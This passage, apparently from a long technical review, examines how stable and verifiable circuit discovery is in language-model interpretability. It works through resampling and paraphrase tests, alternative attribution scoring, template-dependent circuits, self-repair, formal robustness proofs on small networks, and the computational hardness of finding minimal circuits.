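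| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits have the same size and a Jaccard index of J, a fraction (1 − J)/(1 + J) of each circuit's edges is absent from the other. An index of 0.561 corresponds to replacing 28% of the edges, 0.79 to replacing 12%, and 0.80 to replacing 11%. Even the lowest values are far above chance, because two random sets of 30 edges in GPT-2 small would share 0.03 edges on average.

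On average, resampling appears to change circuits more than paraphrasing does, but the comparison is not quite fair because the last column leaves out the verb task. In the five cases with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the gap is wider.

Resampling should give results similar to those from new datasets, because a bootstrap imitates the variation between new samples of the same size, yet it did much worse. On the names task in Llama, circuits from resampled data also matched the full model less often, giving a different output on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The datasets must therefore have differed in some way besides the random choice of prompts, perhaps in size or content. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise, but this is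 doubtful unless the datasets are otherwise comparable.

As a tentative rule, they suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They also suggest that researchers whose circuits fall short warn readers that the structure may be unreliable. Only one of the eight cases passes, verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which scores the maximum of 1.00. In a separate comparison of settings, nearly every setting produced a single-edge circuit for this case. The same edge is easier to find every time if it stands out and the search keeps only that one.

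The rule is also stricter for small circuits, because replacing one edge lowers their index more. If a circuit has fewer than nine edges, replacing one brings the index below 0.8, so the circuit can pass only if most pairs of runs give exactly the same circuit. WASD's average indices under neutral prefixes, about 0.95 and 0.90, are above 0.8, but adding a prefix is a different test from resampling prompts.

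Passing the rule wouldn't show that a circuit is good either. The verb circuits in the two Llama models were among the more stable ones under resampling, yet they gave a different output from the full model on 75% to 80% of prompts.

### New settings on the same data

A circuit also depends on the settings used to find it. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the same data, varying how they estimated the effects, whether they combined scores by sum or median, and which values replaced the original activations. For each task, they compared the seven circuits with a median circuit.

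In Llama Instruct, the lowest overlaps with the median circuit were 0.086 on the years task (for one of the EAP-IG settings) and 0.071 on the names task. The circuits are so small that one can work out what these figures mean:

| Task | Edges in the circuit | Edges in the median circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Highest possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 10 | 28 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
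| Names | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.67 |

Part of the disagreement on the years task is about how many edges to keep. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The two circuits reproduced the full model's output about equally well, differing from it on 20% and 19% of prompts. On the names task, the circuits from every configuration gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so disagreement between them reveals little about how the model works.

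The researchers also varied many choices at once on the years task in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those 464 edges were in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the logits, was in 92%. The Jaccard index gives this small shared core of edges the same weight as the many edges that appeared in only some circuits, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that an index weighted by importance might show more stability.

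Some settings affect both how a circuit is found and what it explains. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, the circuit depended on how much noise they added, and the results were most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances may well pass through different parts of a model. The researchers therefore recommend trying several strengths and reporting how the circuit changes.

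### A scoring rule with less noise

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better estimate removes some of the instability. EAP-IG moves the prompt's embeddings from the corrupted prompt to the original in K equal steps. At each step k, it measures the rate r(k) at which the output responds to an edge's activation a. Their method, CEAP, weights these rates differently:

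Integrated gradients = Σ r(k) × (total change in a) / K

Conductance = Σ r(k) × (change in a during step k)

Integrated gradients assumes that the activation changes by the same amount at every step. But even when the embeddings change evenly, an activation deeper in the model can hardly change at first and then jump. Conductance, which CEAP uses, weights the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed during that step.

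Wu and colleagues give an example with two edges whose contributions are added together. The first behaves as follows:

| Step | Change in activation | Rate | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

This edge changes the output by 2/3, which is also its conductance. Integrated gradients multiplies the edge's total change of 5/3 by the average rate of 2/3 and gets 1.11. The second edge changes by 1 in every step at a constant rate of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, and both methods give it that score. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the first edge higher although the second has more effect. (The paper's scores are three times as large, apparently by mistake, but their order is the same.) The problem doesn't arise here if the edge's own activation moves in equal steps, as a neuron's does in the version Arora and colleagues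 used.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions. In a real model the contributions interact, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. They therefore tested CEAP on the same three tasks in four models, the largest being Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

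Wu and colleagues also studied a kind of variation that is mostly harmless. A circuit's faithfulness can differ enormously between prompts because the formula divides by the full model's response. Suppose that switching from the corrupted prompt to the original changes the full model's output measure by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. Faithfulness is then 21 instead of 1, although the two responses differ by just 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores like this usually came from prompts with very small responses. They recommend adding up the responses over all prompts before dividing, so that such prompts have little effect on the score.

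### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran the stability test separately for each template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for nouns and verbs. Testing templates separately mattered more than the scoring rule. For verb agreement they had 15 patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. They searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences from these templates. The circuits were large enough to bring faithfulness within 0.2 of its ideal value on average. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

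Two of their sentences show why this might happen. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with the second word, "senators". In "The teachers the parent", it has to agree with the last word, "parent". The circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B used an attention head to carry the subject's number to the end of the sentence, which is unnecessary when the subject is the last word. A model could therefore handle the two cases differently, even though both are subject-verb agreement.

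The circuits for these two sentences have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.126. To test whether the difference matters, Wu and colleagues used each circuit on the other sentence. The scores are the probability of the correct verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
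| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

With the circuit from the first sentence, the model preferred the wrong verb form on the second. The circuit from the second sentence worked fairly well on the first. This single pair was presented as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that low overlap can affect which verb form the model prefers.

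Wu and colleagues' 30 templates formed only two groups, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of templates, and two circuits might cover most of their dataset. Their results therefore don't quite support their conclusion that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task because people can express the task in countless ways. The more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet predict which circuit the model will use for a new sentence.

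They also suggest redefining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would group prompts by how the model processes them rather than by their grammar, but each task would then have a single circuit by definition. Without an independent way to decide which prompts belong to a task, a circuit's failure on a new prompt would only show that the prompt belonged to another task.

Wu and colleagues found that a model with fewer connections didn't reuse circuits across templates more than an ordinary model did. They compared one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which complete Python code, with the ordinary model closest to it in prediction error. For closing a quotation with the right mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. For the code that follows "else" or "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Making the models still sparser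 increased the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between the two unrelated tasks, so the models may just have had fewer connections to choose from. These results also show that templates don't always have nearly disjoint circuits like those of the two groups in GPT-2 small.

### Why both results on wording can hold

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average overlap of 0.799, whereas Wu and colleagues found groups of templates with almost no circuit overlap. The results differ mainly because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences.

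A circuit found by averaging over a dataset can stay the same when the prompts are reworded, even though each prompt uses only part of it. Suppose half the prompts use the edges in set A and the other half use those in set B, with no edges in common. A search that averages over all the prompts and keeps enough edges returns A and B together. It returns the same circuit after any paraphrase that preserves the mix, so the Jaccard index between the original and paraphrased circuits is 1. But the index between the circuit for a prompt from the first half and the circuit for one from the second is 0.

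The tasks also differ. The two nearly disjoint groups of circuits appeared in verb agreement, which Méloux and colleagues left out of the paraphrase test because their sentences were so simple. GPT-2 small's perfect stability on verbs is therefore less reassuring. On a task with the same name, the same model had one circuit in one study and two nearly disjoint groups in the other, probably because the second study used many more sentence patterns.

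Mixed datasets can also cause instability. If an edge matters on only half the prompts, its average effect is halved, which may put it close to the cut-off. A random change in the mix of prompts can then determine whether the edge enters the circuit. So some of what looks like noise in the search may reflect a real difference in how the model handles the prompts.

More data can help to distinguish random error from real differences in how the model handles different prompts. A circuit that is unstable because of random error should become more stable as the dataset grows. But if the model uses different mechanisms for two templates, their circuits will remain different however many prompts there are. Computing exact effects is another check, because it removes the error of fast estimates.

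Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with one behaviour having several equally valid circuits, but doesn't prove it, since a larger sample or a better estimate might remove some of the variation.

### Attribution graphs for related questions

An attribution graph explains one prompt, so there is no sample of prompts to resample, but we can check how much of the graph reappears for a similar prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) examined this for Gemma-2-2B with cross-layer transcoders. They used changes of wording mainly to group and label features automatically.

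Testing a feature on several related prompts can prevent a wrong label. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in layer 20 is most active on "is", which alone would suggest that it detects this word. On related prompts written by a language model, it responded to "is", "the" and "as", usually before the word "capital", so Birardi and Paulo labelled it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules use such patterns to give each feature one of four roles, and features with the same role and name form a group. The rules aren't very sensitive to their exact thresholds, since changing any of the main ones by 10% gave a different role to at most 1.5% of features.

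To test the groups, the researchers tried to replace one state's capital with another's by suppressing the first state's features and amplifying the second's. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 4.2% when they used the most influential features with the same total influence. But for the 72.8% figure, they counted the best result from seven combinations of groups for each pair, and they did not do this for the baseline. With all the groups and a fixed strength, the success rate was 31.4%. The labels clearly help, but the difference between 72.8% and 4.2% overstates how much.

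They then measured how many features the graphs for different prompts had in common:

| Subject of the questions | Jaccard index, all layers | Early layers | Late layers | Shared features that stay in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% |

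The first column most likely compares questions with different answers, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland. The appendix describes it as the overlap between five phrasings of the same question, which would make it a measure of stability under paraphrase. But there are 1,225 comparisons for the US states, exactly the number of pairs that 50 states can form, and the counts for the other three subjects also fit pairs of different entities.

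Questions about Dallas and Oakland require the same two steps but involve different places, so one would expect them to share some features and not others. On this reading, an index of 0.465 isn't a sign of instability. The lower overlap in late layers, where the model prepares a specific answer, also fits this expectation. In the middle layers, the overlap was between 0.31 and 0.44.

The features that reappear also behave consistently. Their activation patterns had a stability above 0.90 in every domain, and they were most active on the same token 85% to 98% of the time. These figures exclude features that drop out of the graph, so they don't measure the stability of the whole graph.

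The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, while 55 occur only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. This gives a Jaccard index of 0.56, higher than for most pairs of states. The shared features account for about 63% of the influence in each graph.

Of these 148 features, 29 belong to a different group in each graph. Fifteen of them moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A feature that contributes to both answers is unlikely to be specific to Austin. It may promote capitals in general and have received a narrower label because of the prompt. A reader who compares only the labels would then overestimate how much the explanation changed.

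### One added word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a harmless change of wording. It added one word to the end of a question, either polite ("please"), unrelated ("banana") or insulting. The 900 questions covered science, arithmetic and general knowledge, and the models had to answer each with a single token.

The added word often changed the answer. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 19.9% with polite words and to about 16% with unrelated words or the strongest insults. The accuracy of GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, fell from 64.7% to 63.3% with polite words and to 60.3% with unrelated ones. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so some of the sensitivity comes from forcing the model to answer immediately after an irrelevant word.

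Shimgekar and colleagues also built attribution graphs for three small open models. The most active features often matched the added word, such as a feature for "banana". Any graph that includes the active features has to change like this, because the model has read an extra word. It would be more interesting to know whether the part of the graph that leads to the answer also changes.

The researchers sorted the nodes by how much their activation varied across the added words. They called the least variable quarter "core" nodes and the most variable quarter "variant" nodes. On the science questions, the average activation of the variant nodes rose from 0.051 without an added word to 0.106 with a polite one and 0.134 with the strongest insults. For the core nodes, it fell from 0.280 to between 0.16 and 0.19. They suggest that the added words may redirect the model's computation away from stable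 reasoning and towards parts that are sensitive to wording.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers selected the variant nodes because their activation changed with the added word, so the change isn't surprising. For example, a feature for "banana" is likely to be a variant node, and its activation will rise when someone adds "banana". The differences are also small compared with the variation among nodes. The variant nodes' activation rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations, and the core nodes' fell by 0.03 to 0.05. This fall was statistically significant only for the two stronger categories of insults.

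Influence on the answer gives a fairer comparison, since the researchers didn't use it to select the nodes:

| Nodes | Average change in activation | Average change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41% | 40% |
| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Variant | 202% | 49% |

The core and variant nodes differ greatly in activation, which the researchers used to separate them, but very little in influence. On the general-knowledge questions, the variant nodes' influence even changed less than the core nodes' did.

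The study shows that one irrelevant word can change both the answer and the graph, but not that the changes in the graph caused the wrong answers. A useful first step would be to compare questions where the word changed the answer with questions where it didn't. If the variant nodes became equally active in both, they would probably just be responding to the extra word. A more direct test would be to suppress those nodes and check whether the original answer returned.

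### Which changes an explanation should survive

An explanation should stay the same if a change doesn't affect how the model produces the output. A new sample of sentences from the same template shouldn't matter much, and neither should the order in which a search tries equally good units. Using more steps to compute integrated gradients should only make the result more accurate. If the circuit changes in these cases, the method needs more data or a better estimate.

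Other changes should alter the explanation. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should replace the features for Texas and Austin with those for California and Sacramento, while features for capitals in general can stay. Setting activations to zero instead of their averages can also legitimately change the circuit, because the two experiments measure different effects.

Adding "please" to a prompt may give the graph a node for that word, but if the answer stays the same, the main path to it should usually remain. It therefore makes sense to compare only the active nodes that influence the output, weighted by their influence. If "please" changes the answer, the explanation should change too, and the difference may help show what went wrong.

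A new sentence pattern is the hardest case, because nobody knows in advance whether the model will handle it in the same way. The Jaccard index can't settle this, since two circuits with no edges in common may be interchangeable or may do different things. It is more informative to test each circuit on the other prompt, as Wu and colleagues did with their two sentences:

| Result of exchanging the circuits | Likely reason for the difference |
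|---|---|
| Both circuits work on both prompts | The model has redundant parts, and the search chose different ones |
| Each circuit works only on its own prompt | The model handles the two prompts differently |
| One circuit works on both, the other only on its own | One circuit includes parts that the other prompt needs, or the model's computations partly overlap |
| Neither circuit works even on its own prompt | The search failed, so the difference shows little about the model |

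## Small networks where circuits can be checked exhaustively or proved

When two searches returned different circuits, Méloux and colleagues could not tell whether the model had several valid circuits or the search had too little data. In a network with a handful of units, one can remove this doubt by testing every possible circuit on every possible input, though several explanations may still pass. Somewhat larger networks have too many inputs to try, but software can sometimes prove that a circuit works on all inputs within a given range.

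### Sixteen circuits for one function

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with six units and two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6, and the units have these values:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x2 |
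| v2 and v3 | x1 |
| v4 and v5 | x1 ⊕ x2 |
| v6 | always 0 |

Equal values cancel under ⊕, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. Here, a circuit is any subset of the units, with the others set to 0, and it is faithful if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs.

Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful. Eight contain v1, both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5. The other eight leave out v1 and contain exactly one unit from each pair. Including or excluding v6 does not affect whether a subset is faithful.

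The circuit {v1} copies x2. The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2), which also equals x2. These two circuits share no units and compute x2 in different ways, yet both have a perfect score. More data can't distinguish them, because there are no other inputs to test.

Researchers usually find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Starting instead from an algorithm and looking for the units that carry it out doesn't give a unique answer either, because the algorithm "combine x1 with x1 ⊕ x2" fits four different pairs of units here.

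Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Hadad and colleagues note that one can build x1 ⊕ x2 from two ReLU units:

a = ReLU(x1 − x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1), output = a + b

No input makes a and b both equal to 1, so "a or b" and "exactly one of a and b" both describe the last step correctly on every input. Clamping both units at 1 would give an output of 2, which no input produces, so the result wouldn't clearly support either description.

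*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) names this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It calls the effect perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, since researchers can find several distinct circuits for one language model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

### Choosing between explanations that all pass

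One reply is to add criteria, and the obvious one is size. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. The last column counts how many circuits in the six-unit network qualify:

| Kind of faithful circuit | Requirement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | 5 |
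| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | 1 |

(Hadad and colleagues present the circuit of v1 to v5 as an example that is only quasi-minimal. It is locally minimal too, because removing any one of its five units changes the output.)

Only the strictest requirement leaves a single answer, {v1}, and it doesn't always do so, since the OR gate with two sufficient causes has two smallest circuits. The smallest circuit can also be misleading about the effects of interventions. Someone who believes that v1 alone explains the output would expect removing v2 to change nothing, but removing it from the full network changes the output to x1 ⊕ x2. To predict which single removals matter, a reader needs all of v1 to v5.

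Another reply is to report only what all the valid explanations share. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call the set of units that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit a necessary circuit. In the six-unit network this set is empty, because the minimal sufficient circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no units. Each of v1 to v5 is still necessary in another sense, because ablating it alone in the full network breaks the output.

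One can also accept several explanations and require only that each be useful. This is reasonable if the purpose is to reproduce or control the output, since any of the 16 circuits will do. It is less satisfactory if the explanation is supposed to show how the network arrived at its output, because {v1} and {v2, v4} imply different answers, and passing the same test doesn't make both right. A researcher who has found one of them can call it a sufficient circuit, but not the explanation.

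### Self-repair in language models

Language models also have redundant parts, which are harder to map because other parts of the model can change their output in response to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer partly compensated. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage redundancy. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely token.

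*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. It compared the actual fall in the logit with the fall expected from losing the head's direct contribution. Many heads showed self-repair, and the effect appeared in models of various sizes and families, but it was incomplete.

Some of these heads were in the last layer, so no later attention or MLP block could compensate for their removal. Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has a component of 4 in the direction of the answer, half of it from one head, and a component of 3 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 5, so the answer scores 4/5, or 0.80. Without the head, the components are 2 and 3, the length is 3.61, and the score is 0.55.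 If the divisor had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.40. Normalisation therefore recovers almost 40% of the loss, even though no other part of the model has replaced the head's contribution.

Late blocks that suppress the leading token can have a similar effect. If such a block always removes a quarter of the token's score, an ablation that lowers the score by 2 also reduces the suppression by 0.5, so the final score falls by only 1.5. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small instead start copying the name when the usual heads are ablated. Both look like self-repair if one measures only the final logit, but only the backup heads provide another way to compute the answer.

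More recent work tries to tell such cases apart. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from a set of components already known to matter and removes it. It then looks for components whose own ablation has a larger effect than before:

Growth(c) = effect of ablating c without the known set − effect of ablating c in the full model

where both effects are absolute sizes. In the OR gate, removing h2 has no effect at first, but once h1 is gone it destroys the output, so the growth is as large as possible. Components with high growth are only candidates, and the method goes on to test whether they carry the repair and complete the circuit. It can't start without a known set, so it extends a circuit rather than finding one from nothing.

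*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the value that replaces an activation as a dose, rather than comparing only "present" with "absent". It places zero ablation and mean ablation on one scale, marks which doses stay within the range of ordinary activations, and measures how the effect of one direction in the model changes with the dose applied to another. This matters for self-repair because a large dose may cause a response that the model never shows on normal text.

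The size of a disturbance can also confound results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examined this in a vision model, using controls that disturbed the model at the same place and by the same amount as an ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the disturbance. The same control would be useful for language models, where many of the interventions described so far multiply activations by large factors.

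### Guarantees over a whole range

Testing a circuit on a sample of prompts can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. If the set of possible prompts is small enough, a researcher can test them all. For example, a 12-word prompt has 4,096 versions if the only permitted edits are deletions, so a researcher could calculate the precision of a sufficient set exactly. But if each word can also be replaced by any of 100 others, there are about 10²⁴ versions.

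Inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel, have too many possible values to list, so Hadad and colleagues cover them with software that proves properties of neural networks. Let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit, and δ the largest acceptable difference in output. They define two guarantees.

A circuit is input-robust if, for every input z in a range Z,

|f_C(z, with the other units fixed at α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

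where α is a fixed set of replacement values, such as zeros. The range usually contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel.

A circuit is patching-robust if, for a given input x,

|f_C(x, with the other units fixed at α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

for every α that those units can take together when the full network runs on some input in Z. Here the input stays the same and the replacement values vary.

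Both guarantees extend faithfulness, not precision, so a proof of either would say nothing about whether a set found by WASD is sufficient.

To prove input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A program called α,β-CROWN checks whether any input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of every unit, layer by layer. For example, if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then ReLU(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.1. If the bounds on the final difference stay within δ, no such input exists. If they are too loose to decide, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. For patching-robustness, the two halves receive separate inputs, and the circuit's half copies the values of the units outside the circuit from the full network.

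### When removing one unit at a time fails

To find a small circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through the units in order. They remove each one if the circuit remains faithful without it. One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. It has three units and an input x between 0 and 1:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x), r = x, output = p − q + r

The first two units cancel, so the output is x. With removed units set to zero, the subsets behave as follows:

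| Units kept | Output | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | x | yes |
| q and r | 0 | no |
| p and r | 2x | no |
| p and q | 0 | no |
| r | x | yes |

Removing any one of the units p, q and r breaks the circuit, so the search stops with all three. It never finds that r alone is enough, because it would have to remove p and q together. Repeating the pass gives the same result. WASD's pruning can fail in the same way.

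The search fails because this test of faithfulness isn't monotonic, meaning that adding units to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here the circuit containing only r is faithful, adding p makes it unfaithful, and adding q as well makes it faithful again. With a monotonic test, a single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, the search must have tried and failed to remove a unit that the smaller circuit doesn't include. But the units remaining without it would have included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have been faithful and the removal would have succeeded.

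The unit p alone also gives x on this range, so it is a second one-unit circuit. On negative inputs, p gives 0 while the full network still gives x, so testing negative inputs too would rule out p and leave r. A stricter test can therefore remove some ambiguity between explanations.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together give a monotonic test if the range for the replacement values includes the range for the inputs and the units can take their possible values in any combination. Under these conditions, a faithful circuit stays faithful for every combination of values in the units outside it. Adding one of those units to the circuit therefore keeps it faithful, because this only restricts the unit to its value on the actual input, which is one of the values already covered.

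The condition about combinations is hard to meet. In the three-unit example, p and q are always equal, so p = 0.2 with q = 0.7 never occurs. Suppose the replacement values come from another input z. Keeping only r gives z − z + x, which is correct, but keeping p and r gives x − z + x, which is usually wrong. The test is therefore still not monotonic, and the search still stops at three units. If p and q could vary independently, p − q would no longer always be zero, so r alone would fail the test. The minimality guarantee would then hold, but only because the test had become too strict for the smaller circuit to pass.

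Units in a trained network read the same input and are often correlated, so the condition may well fail in practice. Hadad and colleagues chose suitable ranges for their experiments but don't report checking whether all combinations of values were possible. Their proofs that circuits are faithful don't depend on this condition, but their claims about minimality do.

Subset-minimal circuits can still differ in size. To find the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of units whose removal breaks the full network. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one unit from every blocking set. If the minimal blocking sets are {A} and {B, C}, the smallest circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}. Even when the list of blocking sets is incomplete, the size of the smallest set of units that includes at least one from each listed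 set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If another method finds a faithful circuit of exactly that size, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

### What the proofs cost and what they showed

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, GTSRB of traffic signs, CIFAR-10 of small photographs, and TaxiNet of runway images for steering an aircraft. In the MNIST network the units are neurons, and in the others they are convolutional filters, which apply one pattern detector across an image. For each network, the researchers compared circuits tested only on sampled images with circuits proved to be input-robust at every step:

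| Network | Units | Sampled: size | Sampled: input-robust | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

(One of the paper's tables gives 31 units for MNIST, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10, which total 34.) The sampling method took less than a third of a second on average. The proved circuits are all input-robust by construction, since the search removes a unit only if the program can prove that the circuit holds without it. The informative result is the failure rate of the sampled circuits, which were usually only one to three units smaller than the proved ones.

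How often the sampled circuits failed depends on the test. For MNIST, the original test allowed the correct digit's logit to change by at most 2. When the test instead required the correct digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, so a circuit can fail the original test and still recognise the digit. When each input value could change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits passed the original test, and the proved circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of 34 units. A guarantee over a wide enough range of inputs may require nearly the whole network, and the circuit is then no shorter an explanation than the network itself.

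Patching-robustness has the opposite problem when the range is narrow. On MNIST, the proved circuits averaged 17.0 units, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. Just over half of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were patching-robust. The proved circuits may be smaller because their replacement values came from nearly identical images, so the units outside the circuit kept most of their information. Halving the range reduced the average circuit to 11.3 units. With a range of zero, every unit would keep its original value and even an empty circuit would pass. In a later experiment that combined both guarantees, the search once returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded.

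For patching on CIFAR-10, the program also timed out on 31% of the checks on circuits from zero or mean ablation, and the reported percentages exclude these checks.

Hadad and colleagues tested minimality on 50 MNIST images, using blocking sets of up to three units. With 34 units, there are at most 6,579 groups of up to three to check, and they divided the work among 14 parallel processes. For some images, the circuit from the one-by-one search was the same size as the lower bound, which makes it a smallest circuit if the test was monotonic.

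### The distance to a language model

The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion and some 459,000 neurons at each token position. Checking 34 units took about 18 seconds per unit. At that rate, a single pass over Llama's neurons at one position would take about three months, and each proof would be far harder in the larger network. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ possible groups of three neurons at one position.

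Hadad and colleagues write that verification programs can handle some networks with millions of parameters but still have major difficulties with transformers. The guarantees also suit text less well than images. Brightening a pixel slightly gives another valid image, but slightly changing a word's embedding usually gives one that matches no word. A proof about small changes to embeddings therefore wouldn't cover replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland", or even adding "please".

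### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Faster hardware won't necessarily solve the search problem. Adolfi and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with the size of a multilayer perceptron. One problem they studied is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one known input. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the circuit and one of the network. But the number of possible circuits doubles with every added neuron, so a network of 34 neurons has about 17 billion.

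They prove that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Many versions are also hard to approximate, so no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed factor, of the smallest one. Checking a single candidate can also be hard if the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, not just known ones.

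These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuits in trained language models are among the hard cases, though Adolfi and colleagues argue that researchers' trouble with existing search methods suggests the theory is relevant. Choosing the smallest set of units that covers all blocking sets is also NP-hard in general, but Hadad and colleagues point out that modern solvers often manage it. A search method for language models may therefore work well on many prompts, but guaranteeing the smallest circuit on every prompt would require a great deal of computation or some special property of the model.

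Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues put the units in a fixed order and use a binary search to find one whose removal, after all the units before it, breaks the circuit. Such a unit must exist because the circuit is faithful with no units removed but not with all of them removed. Each test halves the remaining stretch of the list, so 19 tests are enough for 459,000 neurons.

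The search can return a circuit that is much too large to be a short explanation. In the six-unit network, with the units in numerical order, the search first removes v1, v2 and v3, which breaks the output. It then removes only v1, which also breaks the output, and stops. These two tests show that the full network depends on v1, but the search returns all six units as the circuit, including v6, which does nothing.
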